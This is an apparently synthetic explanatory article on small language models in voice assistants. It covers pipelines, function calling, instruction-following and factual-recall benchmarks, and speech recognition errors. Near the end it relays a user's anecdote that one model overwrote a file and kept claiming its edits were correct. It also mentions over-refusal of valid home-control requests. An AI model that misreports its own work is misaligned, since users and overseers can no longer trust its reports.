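# Instruction following in small language models and its use in voice assistants that control devices and services

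## How a spoken request becomes a device action

A small language model is a text-generating program compact enough to run on a phone, a car's computer or a home hub. Developers of voice assistants use these models to turn a spoken request, such as "dim the living room lamp to 50%", into a command that ordinary software can execute. This requires instruction following, which means doing only what is requested, within any stated constraints and in the requested form. Small models hold few facts about the world, so it isn't obvious that they should be good at this, and much depends on what the task requires.

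### Models, tokens and prompts

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, producing an answer one token at a time. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in *Large Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook, with the words "So long and thanks for". The next token is "all" with a probability of 0.44 and "the" with a probability of 0.33. After "all" is added, "the" becomes the most probable next token, at 0.77.

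The parameters are the numbers inside the model that determine these probabilities. Training sets them, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size, since each one takes up memory. FunctionGemma, a Google model for operating apps and devices, has 270 million. *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling* (Rezagholizadeh and Samiee, 2026) reports that a version of it took up 285.6 MB on a phone, or about one byte per parameter. Google's Gemma 3 1B, with a billion parameters, takes up 529 MB, or roughly half a byte per parameter, according to *On-device small language models with multimodality, RAG, and Function Calling* (Sherwood, Chan and colleagues, 2025). Figures this low depend on quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits.

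During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and in doing so learns grammar and many facts. Instruction tuning then trains it further on commands and questions paired with suitable responses. After that, a person can steer the model with a prompt, the text it receives as input, and a developer can put a system prompt in front that the user never sees. Pretraining cannot have taught the model which lamps a particular family owns, and a prompt does not change the model's parameters, so the assistant has to include that list in the prompt each time.

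Researchers disagree about how large a "small" language model can be. *Less Is More* (2026) sets the limit at about 3 billion parameters. *Demystifying Small Language Models for Edge Deployment* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys 68 models of 100 million to 5 billion, while *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) counts models of 1 to 12 billion and sometimes more. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) instead calls a model small if it fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one user, which covered most models under 10 billion parameters in 2025. This last definition will stay useful longest, but it makes experiments hard to compare. For lamps and phones, the relevant range is a few billion parameters at most. Home Assistant, an open-source home-automation program, lists an instruction-tuned model of 4 billion parameters as the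 default on the *Ollama* page of its manual.

### From microphone to lamp

Home Assistant's developer page *Assist pipelines* divides a voice request into four stages: wake word detection, speech to text, intent recognition and text to speech. When a language model does the intent recognition, that stage has three steps.

1. The microphone feeds a small detector that responds to one fixed phrase, such as "Okay Nabu". The rest of the pipeline stays idle until the detector fires.
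2. A speech recognition model turns the sound that follows into a transcript: "dim the living room lamp to 50%". A separate detector for voice activity marks where the command starts and stops.
3. The assistant assembles a prompt. Into it go the transcript, some standing instructions, the devices that the owner has chosen to expose, and a set of function definitions. A function definition gives a function's name, its purpose and the arguments it permits. One of them might describe a function called `set_brightness`, which takes a device and a level from 0 to 100.
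4. The language model writes a function call, a piece of structured text such as `set_brightness(device="living_room_lamp", level=50)`.
5. Ordinary software checks the arguments against the definition, finds the lamp in the device registry (the list of devices in this home, with the identifiers by which software addresses them) and sends the command. The lamp dims. Such a change to the state of a physical device is an actuation.
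6. The software adds the outcome, success or error, to the conversation and runs the model again. This time the model writes a sentence for the user, "The living room lamp is at 50%", and a speech synthesiser reads it out.

In step 4, the model produces only text, which other software uses to control the lamp. Language models "don't inherently support APIs", the interfaces through which programs operate services, so when Amazon rebuilt its assistant as Alexa+ in 2025, it built a new layer to connect them to tens of thousands of services and devices. Such software also limits what a model can do. Through Home Assistant's built-in interface for language models, a model can act only on devices exposed to it and cannot perform administrative tasks.

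The sequence varies between systems. Some newer models take sound directly as input and skip the transcript. A request may also need several rounds of steps 4 and 5, and the sample code in Home Assistant's documentation allows up to ten. Each run of the model takes time. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee tested typed requests in a demonstration app on a Pixel 8 Pro. They measured roughly 9 seconds for the model to produce the call, 2 seconds to execute it and 2 more for the reply. The trials were informal and used the phone's main processor, not its graphics chip.

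### The older design: intents and slots

Voice assistants switched lamps on and off long before they used language models of this kind. Their design goes back to GUS, a 1977 travel-planning program. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes this design as the dominant one in industry for over 30 years. The system fills in a form, called a frame, whose blanks are called slots. For "Wake me tomorrow at 6", it identifies the domain (alarm clock), the intent (set an alarm) and the value of the time slot (six o'clock the next day). The simplest systems do this with handwritten patterns that match phrases such as "wake me up", "set an alarm" or "get me up". Most use a classifier trained on labelled sentences, which picks the intent and tags each word as the start of a slot value, its continuation, or neither.

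Developers for Amazon's Alexa still write these forms. In *Create the Interaction Model for Your Skill*, Amazon asks them to list the intents, each intent's slots, and as many sample phrases as they can think of. A skill, which is an add-on for one purpose, can have at most 250 intents. For the lamp, a developer would write a brightness intent with one slot for the device and another for the level.

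Within its limits, this design works very well and runs on modest hardware, so people who only want commands like "turn on the kitchen light" have little reason to replace it. In *Snips Voice Platform*, Coucke, Saade and colleagues (2018) ran the whole chain offline on a Raspberry Pi 3, a single-board computer with 1 GB of memory. The network they chose for recognising speech sounds had 2.6 million parameters and took up 10 MB. They could keep it that small because they also restricted the vocabulary to what the assistant's skills needed. Peng, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Spoken Function Calling* that models of this older sort exceed 95% accuracy on three standard test sets with between 7 and 16 intents.

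Voice assistants can fail when a request is worded in a way the developer did not foresee. Home Assistant's built-in assistant matches transcripts against templates such as "turn on the {name}", and *Voice Chapter 11* (Home Assistant, 2025) says this method can be inflexible and lead to the reply "Sorry, I couldn't understand that". Its developers have since added a matcher, at first only for English, that copes better with extra words and rephrasings. The new matcher does not help with requests that name no device or action. *Sasha* (King, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples "make it cozy" and "help me sleep better", which assistants of the time failed to understand because they could not relate devices and settings to human situations.

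Requests for several actions are also awkward for a classifier that picks one intent, because it can't output a second. Researchers extended the design to handle multiple intents, and Peng and colleagues describe a collection of in-car commands with up to five in a single request. A model that writes function calls can write several for one request. In a game that Google built to demonstrate FunctionGemma, the model turns the spoken command "Plant sunflowers in the top row and water them" into separate calls for planting and watering, running entirely on the phone.

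New kinds of device expose the deepest limit. A template can take the name of a new lamp without difficulty, but a robot mower needs an intent of its own, and "mow the lawn" did nothing in Home Assistant's template system until its developers had written one. Peng and colleagues express the difference as two mappings. The older design is

(A, S_int, S_slot) → Y

where A is the audio, S_int and S_slot are fixed sets of intent and slot labels, and Y is the chosen intents with their slot values. Function calling is

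(A, E, D_func) → Y

where E is the context, D_func is the set of function definitions, and Y is now a list of calls with named arguments. The older systems learn their labels in training. Function definitions arrive in the prompt, so a developer can add one without retraining the model, and each definition states which arguments belong to which function. In one of their examples a user asks to delete a reminder for a doctor's appointment at 8 the next morning. Working with intent and slot labels, the model returned the appointment and lost the time. With a function definition it returned both.

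A very small model may not use an unfamiliar definition well. Before further training, FunctionGemma got only 29.3% of requests fully right when Rezagholizadeh and Samiee gave it fifteen phone functions, most of which Google's own phone version doesn't cover. Being able to add a function in the prompt is therefore less useful at this size than the second formula suggests.

### Why run the model locally

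Most people know voice assistants as cloud services, where the device sends the request to a data centre that can run large models. Moving the work to an edge device, meaning hardware near the user such as a phone, speaker, car or single-board computer, gives up some of that capability. Home Assistant wrote in *AI agents for the smart home* (2024) that cloud models gave the best results at the time. People still want local models, and their oldest reason is privacy. A voice assistant has a live microphone in a private room, and Coucke and colleagues cite the French data protection authority's advice to switch it off when possible and to warn guests about it. The requests themselves can contain contact names, phone numbers and messages. A local language model only partly solves the privacy problem if the speech recognition in step 2 still happens in the cloud, as it does in some Home Assistant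 set-ups.

Local operation is faster only where the hardware is quick enough or the prompt short enough, so delay is a weaker argument for it than it first appears. A local model avoids the trip across the network, but it still has to compute. The Pixel demonstration took 13 seconds, and Home Assistant's developers wrote in 2024 that nobody could expect a user to wait 8 seconds for a light.

In *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026) ran 280 test cases from a working home-automation system through nine models. Claude Sonnet 5, a large hosted model from Anthropic, cost $12.13 for the set, or about four cents a call. The local models had no per-call charge, but the owner of such a system still pays for hardware and electricity. In this test, the local models ran on an NVIDIA machine with 128 GB of memory, much more than a home hub has.

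Of the reasons to run the model on the device, working without a connection needs the fewest qualifications. In *Voice Intelligence at the Brilliance Edge*, Chu (2025) built assistants on a Raspberry Pi 5 designed for rural areas without internet access, and Sherwood and colleagues suggest field technicians out of network range as possible users. On its *FunctionGemma* page, Google DeepMind proposes dividing the work, with the small model processing common commands on the device and passing complex ones to a larger model.

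### What the job demands of the model

The lamp request requires very little knowledge of the world. The prompt supplies the lamp's name, the function and the permitted range. The model has to connect "dim" with brightness, copy the right identifier, write 50 and stop. This suggests that small models might suffice because device control depends more on following a short specification than on knowledge, and training can teach a model to follow specifications even if it has room for few facts. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* argues more broadly that most calls to a language model inside a larger system are narrow and repetitive and so do not require a large one.

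Small models may not follow instructions about output format. *Less Is More*, which concerns a mobile word game, found that a small model asked for JSON, a common structured text format, may translate the field names into another language, break off halfway, or produce a well-formed answer with the wrong values. Software can easily catch the first two faults, but a well-formed command that names the wrong lamp is much harder to detect.

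A request may also require more than following explicit instructions. "Make it cozy" requires some idea of what people find cozy, and *AdaHome* (Lim, Li and Stein, 2026) treats such underspecified requests as a different problem from explicit device control, one that depends on the speaker's preferences. The specification can also be long. In the system that Kasnesis and colleagues tested, the prompt for controlling devices contained the entire device registry and averaged 28,122 tokens, more than three times what Home Assistant allots a local model by default. Home Assistant advises exposing fewer than 25 entities (individual sensors, controls and functions) to local models.

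Mistakes in this setting have physical results. When Home Assistant's developers first let language models control devices in 2024, one of their examples was an automation that skips country songs, where a mistake does little harm. But the same assistant can unlock doors and open windows, and others control thermostats and ovens. A false statement in a chat window has no effect until somebody believes it, whereas a mistaken function call can unlock the front door while the owner is out. Kasnesis and colleagues therefore mark a response wrong if it includes any action the user did not request, reasoning that in a house "an unwanted action is worse than none". Acting when no action was called for is known as over-actuation. The opposite error, over-refusal, is doing nothing when the request was valid, which can also be unsafe, for example when the user asks for the heating to be turned on during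 a freezing night.

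## How small models compare on instructions and on facts

The best small language models of 2026 follow short, explicit instructions as well as leading models of 2025, but they still recall far fewer facts. Both comparisons rest on benchmark scores, which can be misleading. A model may have been trained on the instructions in the test, or it may score well on facts because it declines questions it would get wrong.

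### Checking instructions with a program

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark that uses only instructions a short program can check. This avoids relying on people, who disagree about whether a text meets an instruction such as "write with a funny tone", or on a second language model as judge, which makes errors. Each of the 541 prompts contains one to three instructions, drawn from 25 types that include a minimum number of words, a required keyword, a ban on commas and an answer entirely in JSON.

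One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, requests a name, a location and a year, and adds "Use less than 487 words". The sample response gives John Gamgee, London and 1876, in eleven words. The check amounts to one line of code:

```
len(response.split()) < 487
```

Eleven is less than 487, so the response passes. The program does not check the name, so a response naming the wrong builder would also pass. IFEval therefore measures how well a model keeps to a stated form, almost independently of what the model knows.

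Strict scoring checks the response exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring checks eight versions of the response and accepts it if any version passes. The versions come from every combination of three edits: removing the asterisks that mark bold or italic type, dropping the first line, and dropping the last line. The edits can remove additions such as an opening "Sure, here it is:". *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives the example of correct JSON after a chatty opening, which fails the strict check and passes the loose one. Loose scoring also passes some real failures, for instance when dropping a line brings an overlong answer under its limit. The strict score is more relevant to device control because software that expects a function call cannot execute one that begins with "Sure".

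IFEval's strict and loose scoring methods can each count single instructions or whole prompts, and a prompt counts only if the model followed every instruction in it. Under strict scoring, GPT-4 in November 2023 followed 83.6% of the instructions and got 76.9% of the prompts fully right. Under loose scoring, the figures were 85.4% and 79.3%. These four scores for one model span more than eight points, so small differences between figures from different publishers mean little.

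### Familiar and unfamiliar constraints

IFEval soon stopped separating good models from better ones. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) noted that models with as few as 2 billion parameters were scoring above 80%. They attributed this to overfitting: the models had learned to follow IFEval's 25 constraint types, but not constraints in general. To test this, they built IFBench, which adds 58 new constraint types to 300 unreleased prompts from real conversations. One constraint, for example, requires a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. As in IFEval, programs check the answers.

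In *Introducing LFM2.5*, Liquid AI, which develops models for edge devices, compares its LFM2.5-1.2B with five models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The scores below are percentages from that comparison. Multi-IF tests conversations of several turns, and MMLU-Pro is an academic exam.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | Multi-IF | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 86.2 | 47.3 | 61.0 | 44.4 |
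| Granite-4.0-h-1b | 80.1 | 24.9 | 47.6 | 27.6 |
| Granite-4.0-1b | 79.6 | 21.0 | 43.7 | 33.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73.7 | 21.3 | 56.5 | 42.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.3 | 20.5 | 44.3 | 14.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.4 | 15.9 | 30.2 | 20.8 |

Every model scores much lower on IFBench than on IFEval. The drop is 39 points for LFM2.5-1.2B and 59 for Granite-4.0-1b. Granite-4.0-1b leads Qwen3-1.7B by six points on IFEval, but the two are level on IFBench. Part of a model's IFEval score evidently comes from training on IFEval's own constraint types, and that training does not carry over to IFBench.

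Practice cannot explain the whole gap, though. Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately included challenging constraints, so IFBench is harder as well as less familiar. Large models show the gap too. *STAIF* (2026) lists GPT-4.1, a large OpenAI model from 2025, at 87.8% on IFEval and 38.7% on IFBench with strict scoring of whole prompts. GPT-4.1's most lenient IFBench score is 47.5%, about the same as LFM2.5-1.2B's score.

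Two experiments by Pyatkin and colleagues separate familiarity from difficulty. Both trained Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, by rewarding it whenever a program confirmed it had met a constraint. In the first, they trained it on 29 new constraint types plus between 5 and 25 of IFEval's own. IFEval scores were highest with all 25 included, while IFBench scores changed much less. In the second, they kept the constraint types the same and changed the numbers. For example, they trained the model on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested it on limits of 1 to 20. It did consistently worse than models trained on the same range as the test or a wider one. A general ability to count sentences would work for any limit, so part of what the model had learned was specific to the numbers it had seen.

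Voice assistants control devices through a few fixed formats, so training a model directly on those formats should help even if the skill does not generalise. The IFBench score matters more when a developer adds a function with an unusual rule, such as a heater that accepts only half-degree steps. Neither benchmark covers everything a spoken request can contain. *LIFT* (2026) classifies the constraints in both as global, meaning they apply to the whole response, whereas "Turn off everything except the hall light" limits one part of the task.

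### Scores from 2.6 to 10 billion parameters

In August 2026 Liquid AI released a larger model, LFM2.5-2.6B. Its announcement, *Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B* (2026), reports a score of 59 on IFBench, compared with 48 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, which has nearly twice as many parameters. The next table combines these results with the factual scores that Liquid AI published on the model's download page. The parameter counts include embeddings, the lookup tables that turn tokens into numbers. Embeddings make up more than half of Gemma 4 E2B's parameters, so Google markets it by its 2.3 billion "effective" parameters.

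| Model | Parameters (billions) | IFBench | Multi-IF | AA-Omniscience index | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2.7 | 59.2 | 80.1 | −29.5 | 8.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.7 | 48.4 | 55.7 | −54.3 | 17.6% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 5.1 | 34.1 | 69.4 | −74.5 | 6.4% | 80.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8.0 | 39.2 | 77.4 | −49.0 | 8.3% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.7 | 56.5 | 62.6 | −50.4 | 21.3% | 71.7% |

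Model size predicts IFBench scores poorly. The smallest model, LFM2.5-2.6B, comes first, and the 8-billion-parameter Gemma comes fourth. Its maker ran these tests, so LFM2.5-2.6B's lead deserves some caution. The model also always writes out its reasoning before it answers, which can raise its score but slows its responses on a phone.

The models rank differently on Multi-IF. *Multi-IF* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends IFEval's prompts into 4,501 three-turn conversations in eight languages. Each new turn adds an instruction, such as writing the whole response in capitals, and the earlier instructions stay in force. Gemma 4 E4B beats Qwen3.5-9B by 15 points on Multi-IF but trails it by 17 on IFBench. Multi-IF tests IFEval's familiar constraints in more languages, so a model can do well on it without handling new kinds of constraint well.

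Language can matter as much as the choice of model. On the first turn, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 averaged 80% in English, 64% in Chinese and 59% in Hindi, so a Hindi-speaking household would get a noticeably worse assistant than an English-speaking one.

*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) placed one to three IFBench constraints in conversations of 4 to 10 turns and required the last response to satisfy all of them. Google's frontier model Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 48.4% of the tasks and Qwen3.5-4B on 14.8%. Size explains only part of that difference, because Gemini reasoned before it answered and the Qwen models had their reasoning switched off. Without reasoning, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 22.3%, only 7.5 points more than the 4-billion-parameter model. With reasoning, it scored 37.6%.

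### Right answers, wrong answers and no answer

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual recall with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, gave the models no search tool and instructed them to answer only if confident. They combined the results in one index:

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Here c is the number of correct answers, p the number of partially correct answers, i the number of incorrect answers and a the number of abstentions. A wrong answer lowers the index by as much as a right answer raises it, and abstaining does neither. Subtracting the index from the percentage of right answers therefore gives the percentage of wrong ones, which is how the last column of the table above was calculated.

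LFM2.5-2.6B has the best index of the five models because it gave far fewer wrong answers, leaving 54% of the questions unanswered or only partly answered. It got 8.1% of the questions right, while Qwen3.5-9B got 21.3%, so its right answers do not support Liquid AI's conclusion in its announcement that the model "leads on knowledge". A program that declined every question would score 0, which would beat all five models and would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the original test. On the download page for LFM2.5-2.6B, Liquid AI recommends against using it for knowledge-heavy tasks.

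Abstaining is still useful because it lets a developer pass a question, such as when a museum opened, to a search tool or a larger model. But the models had been told to abstain when unsure, so a good score on the index partly reflects instruction following, which small models are supposed to be good at. The share of right answers is a better measure of stored knowledge. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest share, at 39%. Those two are no longer the newest frontier models, and the five small models were tested only on the public part of the benchmark, but the gap between the two groups is large enough that the comparison still holds.

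Small models do better on MMLU-Pro, which sets multiple-choice questions on academic subjects with up to ten options each. Google DeepMind reports 60.0% for Gemma 4 E2B, 69.4% for E4B and 85.2% for the 31-billion-parameter version. E2B answers only 6% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly. The options on MMLU-Pro help, and a model can work out many of the answers instead of remembering them. At around a billion parameters, scores range from 14% for Gemma 3 1B to 44% for LFM2.5-1.2B, and differences in how many facts the models store are unlikely to explain the whole gap. An MMLU-Pro score therefore tends to overstate how much a small model knows.

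### Why facts take up parameters

A model can learn one procedure for multiplication and use it on numbers it has never seen. No procedure yields the year in which a particular bridge opened, so the model has to store it. This distinction is the starting point of Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. Li cites two measurements of how much a parameter can hold. Allen-Zhu and Li, working with artificial facts, found about 2 bits, and Morris and colleagues found about 3.6. Rounded outwards, that makes 2 to 4 bits per parameter. For a model with 1.2 billion parameters:

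1.2 billion × 2 bits = 2.4 billion bits = 300 MB

1.2 billion × 4 bits = 4.8 billion bits = 600 MB

Real models store far fewer facts than these figures would allow. Picking out one year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits, so even the lower figure would leave room for more than 260 million opening years. But the same parameters also have to hold grammar, vocabulary and every procedure the model has learned, and a fact usually has to appear many times in the training text before the model retains it. Li cites an estimate by Xingyu Lu and colleagues (2024) that memorising all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data. At that rate, 1.2 billion parameters would hold roughly 0.1% of it.

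Developers of very small models plan around this limit. For example, *IronLLM* (2026), which describes models of 0.6 billion parameters, reports that small models struggled to absorb highly specialised text early in training and that such text might harm their general language ability. The developers therefore reduced the share of technical documents and research papers in the first stage, but kept encyclopedic text throughout.

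Li's main contribution is a test of how recall varies with size. It contains 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, asking for example when an institution opened or what a given computer scientist works on. An automatic audit for ambiguous names later reduced the set to 1,311. Li fitted a line to the results of 93 open models, which range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(N) + constant

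N is the number of parameters in billions. The fit has an R² of 0.91, so size alone accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy. Multiplying the parameters by ten adds about 16 percentage points, and doubling them adds about 5.

Li tested whether newer training methods fit more facts into a model of a given size, using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At fixed size, accuracy rose by 0.13 points a month, which is not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33). In this second fit, doubling the parameters adds 4.5 points. A gain of 0.33 points a month, the top of the interval, would add as much in about 14 months. The data are thus compatible with models becoming twice as efficient at storing facts about every 14 months, but not with much faster progress.

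Li's choice of questions biases the test towards a neat relation between size and accuracy. Li used six reference models of increasing size to set each question's level of obscurity, and dropped questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong, about 15% of the candidates. Li repeated the fit with each model left out in turn and got almost the same result, but this can't remove the bias, because the questions stayed the same. The test also counts a refusal as ignorance, which lowers the scores of models that refuse more often. Two outside readers, Sturb and LawrenceC, found that the scoring in an earlier version did not match its description. Li then simplified the scoring and published the effect of the alternatives.

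Other evidence supports this. On SimpleQA, a separate test of facts, scores for models of a fixed size rose by only 0.03 points a month, although Li had figures for just ten models. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of fact by asking models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and looking them up. Among 16 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters, model size and the amount of published work on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in the quality of the references. Within single model families, they explained 74% to 94%. Qwen3-8B scored 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, so nearly all its references were unusable.

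Small models keep common facts but lose rare ones, which matters for voice assistants. An assistant may reliably name the capital of France but still invent the year a local museum opened. Device control largely avoids this problem because the prompt includes the device names.

### Does skill fit into fewer parameters?

Li contrasts the flat trend for facts with the Densing Law, a reported trend in which models' capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. Li argues that procedural skills such as reasoning and instruction following compress into ever smaller models, but facts do not. If facts had followed the Densing Law, accuracy on Li's questions would have risen by about 1.3 points a month for models of a fixed size, ten times the observed figure. This is good evidence against applying the law to facts, but it provides no evidence about skills, which the questions do not test.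 Li also assumed, rather than measured, how a model's parameters are divided among facts, procedures and language.

To measure skills, Li uses scores that developers published for other benchmarks. For models of a fixed size, these scores rose by 2.0 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and by 0.8 points a month on MMLU-Pro. These gains contrast sharply with the SimpleQA results, but developers know GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro and can train models for them, much as they did with IFEval. Neither test measures instruction following.

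Pyatkin and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they compared versions of one model, which held its size constant. After its first round of instruction tuning, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored 72.8% on IFEval, 20.7% on IFBench and 65.9% on MMLU, an older academic exam related to MMLU-Pro. A later version, which had also learned from human-style preferences and from the constraint-checking programs, scored 92.2%, 44.6% and 66.4%. Instruction following improved greatly, while exam knowledge barely changed. The IFBench gain is stronger evidence of this improvement than the IFEval gain, since the training had not included IFBench's constraints.

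Despite this improvement, the model's score on AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to judge general helpfulness, fell from 33.5 to 21.3 in the last stage of training. Models trained this way tended to prioritize the constraint over the task. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice, such a model may follow the rule but produce a poor recipe. A voice assistant with the same tendency might return a correctly formatted call for the wrong action.

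Smaller models also lose more ability on some skills than on others. Gemma 4 E2B scores 24.5% on Tau2, a test of long customer-service tasks with function calls, while the 31-billion-parameter version scores 76.9%. This 52-point gap is twice the gap on MMLU-Pro. The case for small models is therefore strongest for brief, well-specified instructions and weakens as tasks get longer.

### Many steps, many constraints, long conversations

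Part of the trouble with longer tasks is arithmetic. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets n steps right with probability pⁿ. For five steps at 95%:

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

An assistant that handles 95% of single commands correctly would complete a five-command request only 77% of the time. To complete 95% of such requests, the assistant would need to get about 99% of the individual commands right. In a household that gives 20 single commands a day, an assistant that is 95% reliable makes one mistake a day on average.

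Real failures are not independent, and Xu and colleagues' results show how far off the formula can be. Most models' pass rate with three constraints was about a third of their pass rate with one. A model that passed 41% of the single-constraint tasks would therefore pass about 14% of those with three, whereas independence predicts 0.41³, or 7%. Failures thus seem to cluster in the same responses. Some of the difference may also come from the choice of tasks, since Xu and colleagues kept only those that a strong model could solve, which removed the hardest combinations. In a home, failures would cluster if the model misread the name of one lamp every time. The formula underestimates the pass rate in such cases and overestimates it when one mistake causes the next.

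*When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found that models performed worse as the number of instructions in a single prompt grew. The effect of a long conversation is less clear. In Multi-IF, OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 87.7% on the first turn to 70.7% on the third, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 68.8% to 54.2%. Both lost about a fifth of their initial score. He and colleagues observed that models increasingly dropped instructions they had followed on earlier turns. Xu and colleagues, however, found no detectable difference between conversations of 4 and 10 turns, and models broke early constraints no more often than recent ones.

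The designs of the two tests may explain the disagreement. In Multi-IF, every turn adds an instruction, so later turns are harder even if the model retains all the earlier ones. The model's own responses also stay in the conversation, including any mistakes. Xu and colleagues varied the number of constraints and the number of turns separately, and filled the earlier turns with text that a strong model had written in advance. Their test isolates the effect of conversation length but leaves out the effect of a model's own earlier mistakes, which would be present in real use.

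Those mistakes probably matter, since errors compounded over successive exchanges in MT-Eval, an earlier comparison described in the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025). Xu and colleagues cite SEQUOR, a 50-turn benchmark on which accuracy falls as the conversation grows. In *MTAC-IFBench* (2026), which tests multi-turn programming tasks, most of the 11 large models had no task in which they still satisfied every constraint after six turns. One user who commented on Liquid AI's announcement reported that LFM2.5-2.6B overwrote a file by mistake, repeatedly described its edits as correct and did not recover when shown the evidence. This is a single anecdote, but a voice assistant could fail in the same way if it misread an error message from a lamp and reported success.

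Most voice commands take only one turn, so they avoid much of this. Their prompts can still be very long, as in the home-automation system that Kasnesis and colleagues tested. Google DeepMind tested whether the Gemma 4 models could find the right one of eight similar items in a text of 128,000 tokens. E2B averaged 19.1%, E4B 25.4% and the 31-billion-parameter model 66.4%. The task resembles finding one lamp among many similar entries, but the text was more than four times as long as the home-automation system's average prompt, so these figures do not predict an error rate for device control. A shorter list makes the search easier, which is a good reason to follow Home Assistant's advice to expose only a few entities to a local model.

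## Wake words, speech recognition and audio models

A small language model can follow a short command if it receives the right words. In a voice assistant, those words come from other programs, which have to detect when somebody is addressing the device and when the command ends, then turn the sound into text. These programs often get only one word wrong, but that can be enough to send a command to the wrong room. In recent tests of function calling, large models scored 2 to 5 percentage points lower on spoken requests than on typed ones. Small models scored 6 or 7 points lower even on the simplest commands.

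### The parts of a speech cascade

A speech cascade chains separate models for speech recognition, language and speech synthesis. Two detectors come before the recogniser. The values below are typical, but products vary widely.

| Stage | Input | Output | Parameters | Delay | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake-word detector | The last second or so of sound | Wake or stay idle | Tens to hundreds of thousands | A fraction of a second | Fires on a similar phrase, or misses the real one |
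| End-of-speech detector | Sound after the wake word | A signal to stop recording | Up to a few million | Half a second to a second of silence | Cuts the speaker off at a pause |
| Speech recogniser | The recorded command | A transcript | A few million to several billion | Under a second to several seconds | Writes a similar-sounding word |
| Speech synthesiser | The text of the reply | Sound | A few million to about 100 million | Often under a second before the first sound | Mispronounces names |

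A wake-word detector cuts the sound into short overlapping windows and measures the energy at each frequency. From these measurements, a small neural network estimates the probability that someone has just spoken the wake phrase. The detector wakes the assistant when that probability passes a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false activations but more missed wake words. Developers count false activations per hour because even a small percentage of errors can mean frequent activations. A detector that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so a false activation rate of 0.01% would wake the assistant 3.6 times an hour. The user can simply repeat a missed wake word, but a false activation sends whatever a bystander or the television says next to the rest of the system.

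The simplest end-of-speech detector waits for a fixed length of silence. A short wait makes the assistant feel quick but cuts off people who pause to think. If someone says "Turn off the lights in the", hesitates, and then adds "kitchen", a detector that triggers during the pause may leave the language model with a command to turn off all the lights. Later stages may not catch the error because the shortened command is valid.

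Newer detectors also use what the person has said. Mistral's *Voxtral Transcribe 3* describes a family of recognisers released in December 2026, whose real-time version has a separate output that predicts whether the speaker has finished. Pauses remain difficult, though. For *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded 12 people making 100 requests with natural hesitations, mostly through built-in microphones. The six systems they tested completed 33% to 56% of the requests that contained a mid-sentence pause. In 33% of its turns, their cascade began speaking before the user had finished.

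### How one wrong word changes a command

The standard measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the recogniser replaced with others (substitutions), D the number it left out (deletions), I the number it added (insertions) and N the number of words the person actually said. Take the ten-word command "Set the bedroom to fifteen and don't lock the door". Each of these transcripts contains one error:

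- "Set **a** bedroom to fifteen and don't lock the door" (harmless)
- "Set the **bathroom** to fifteen and don't lock the door" (wrong room)
- "Set the bedroom to **fifty** and don't lock the door" (wrong number)
- "Set the bedroom to fifteen and lock the door" (lost negation)

All four transcripts have a word error rate of 1/10, or 10%, but the first leads to the right action and the last may lock somebody out. An average over thousands of sentences doesn't show this difference, because most words in most sentences matter as little as "the".

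*Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) tested British speakers' requests to a financial voice assistant. The recognisers got the name of one common retailer right in only 56.3% of 2,703 utterances, producing 197 different versions of it and omitting it in 24.4%. The phrase "last quarter" appeared word for word in 43.3% of transcriptions. The function calls depended on these words, and even in clean audio, 21.9% of the calls were wrong. A third of the wrong calls had an error in the time period, while fewer than 1% named the wrong financial measure. A home assistant also has to recognise specific names, such as that of a lamp a family has named after a cartoon character.

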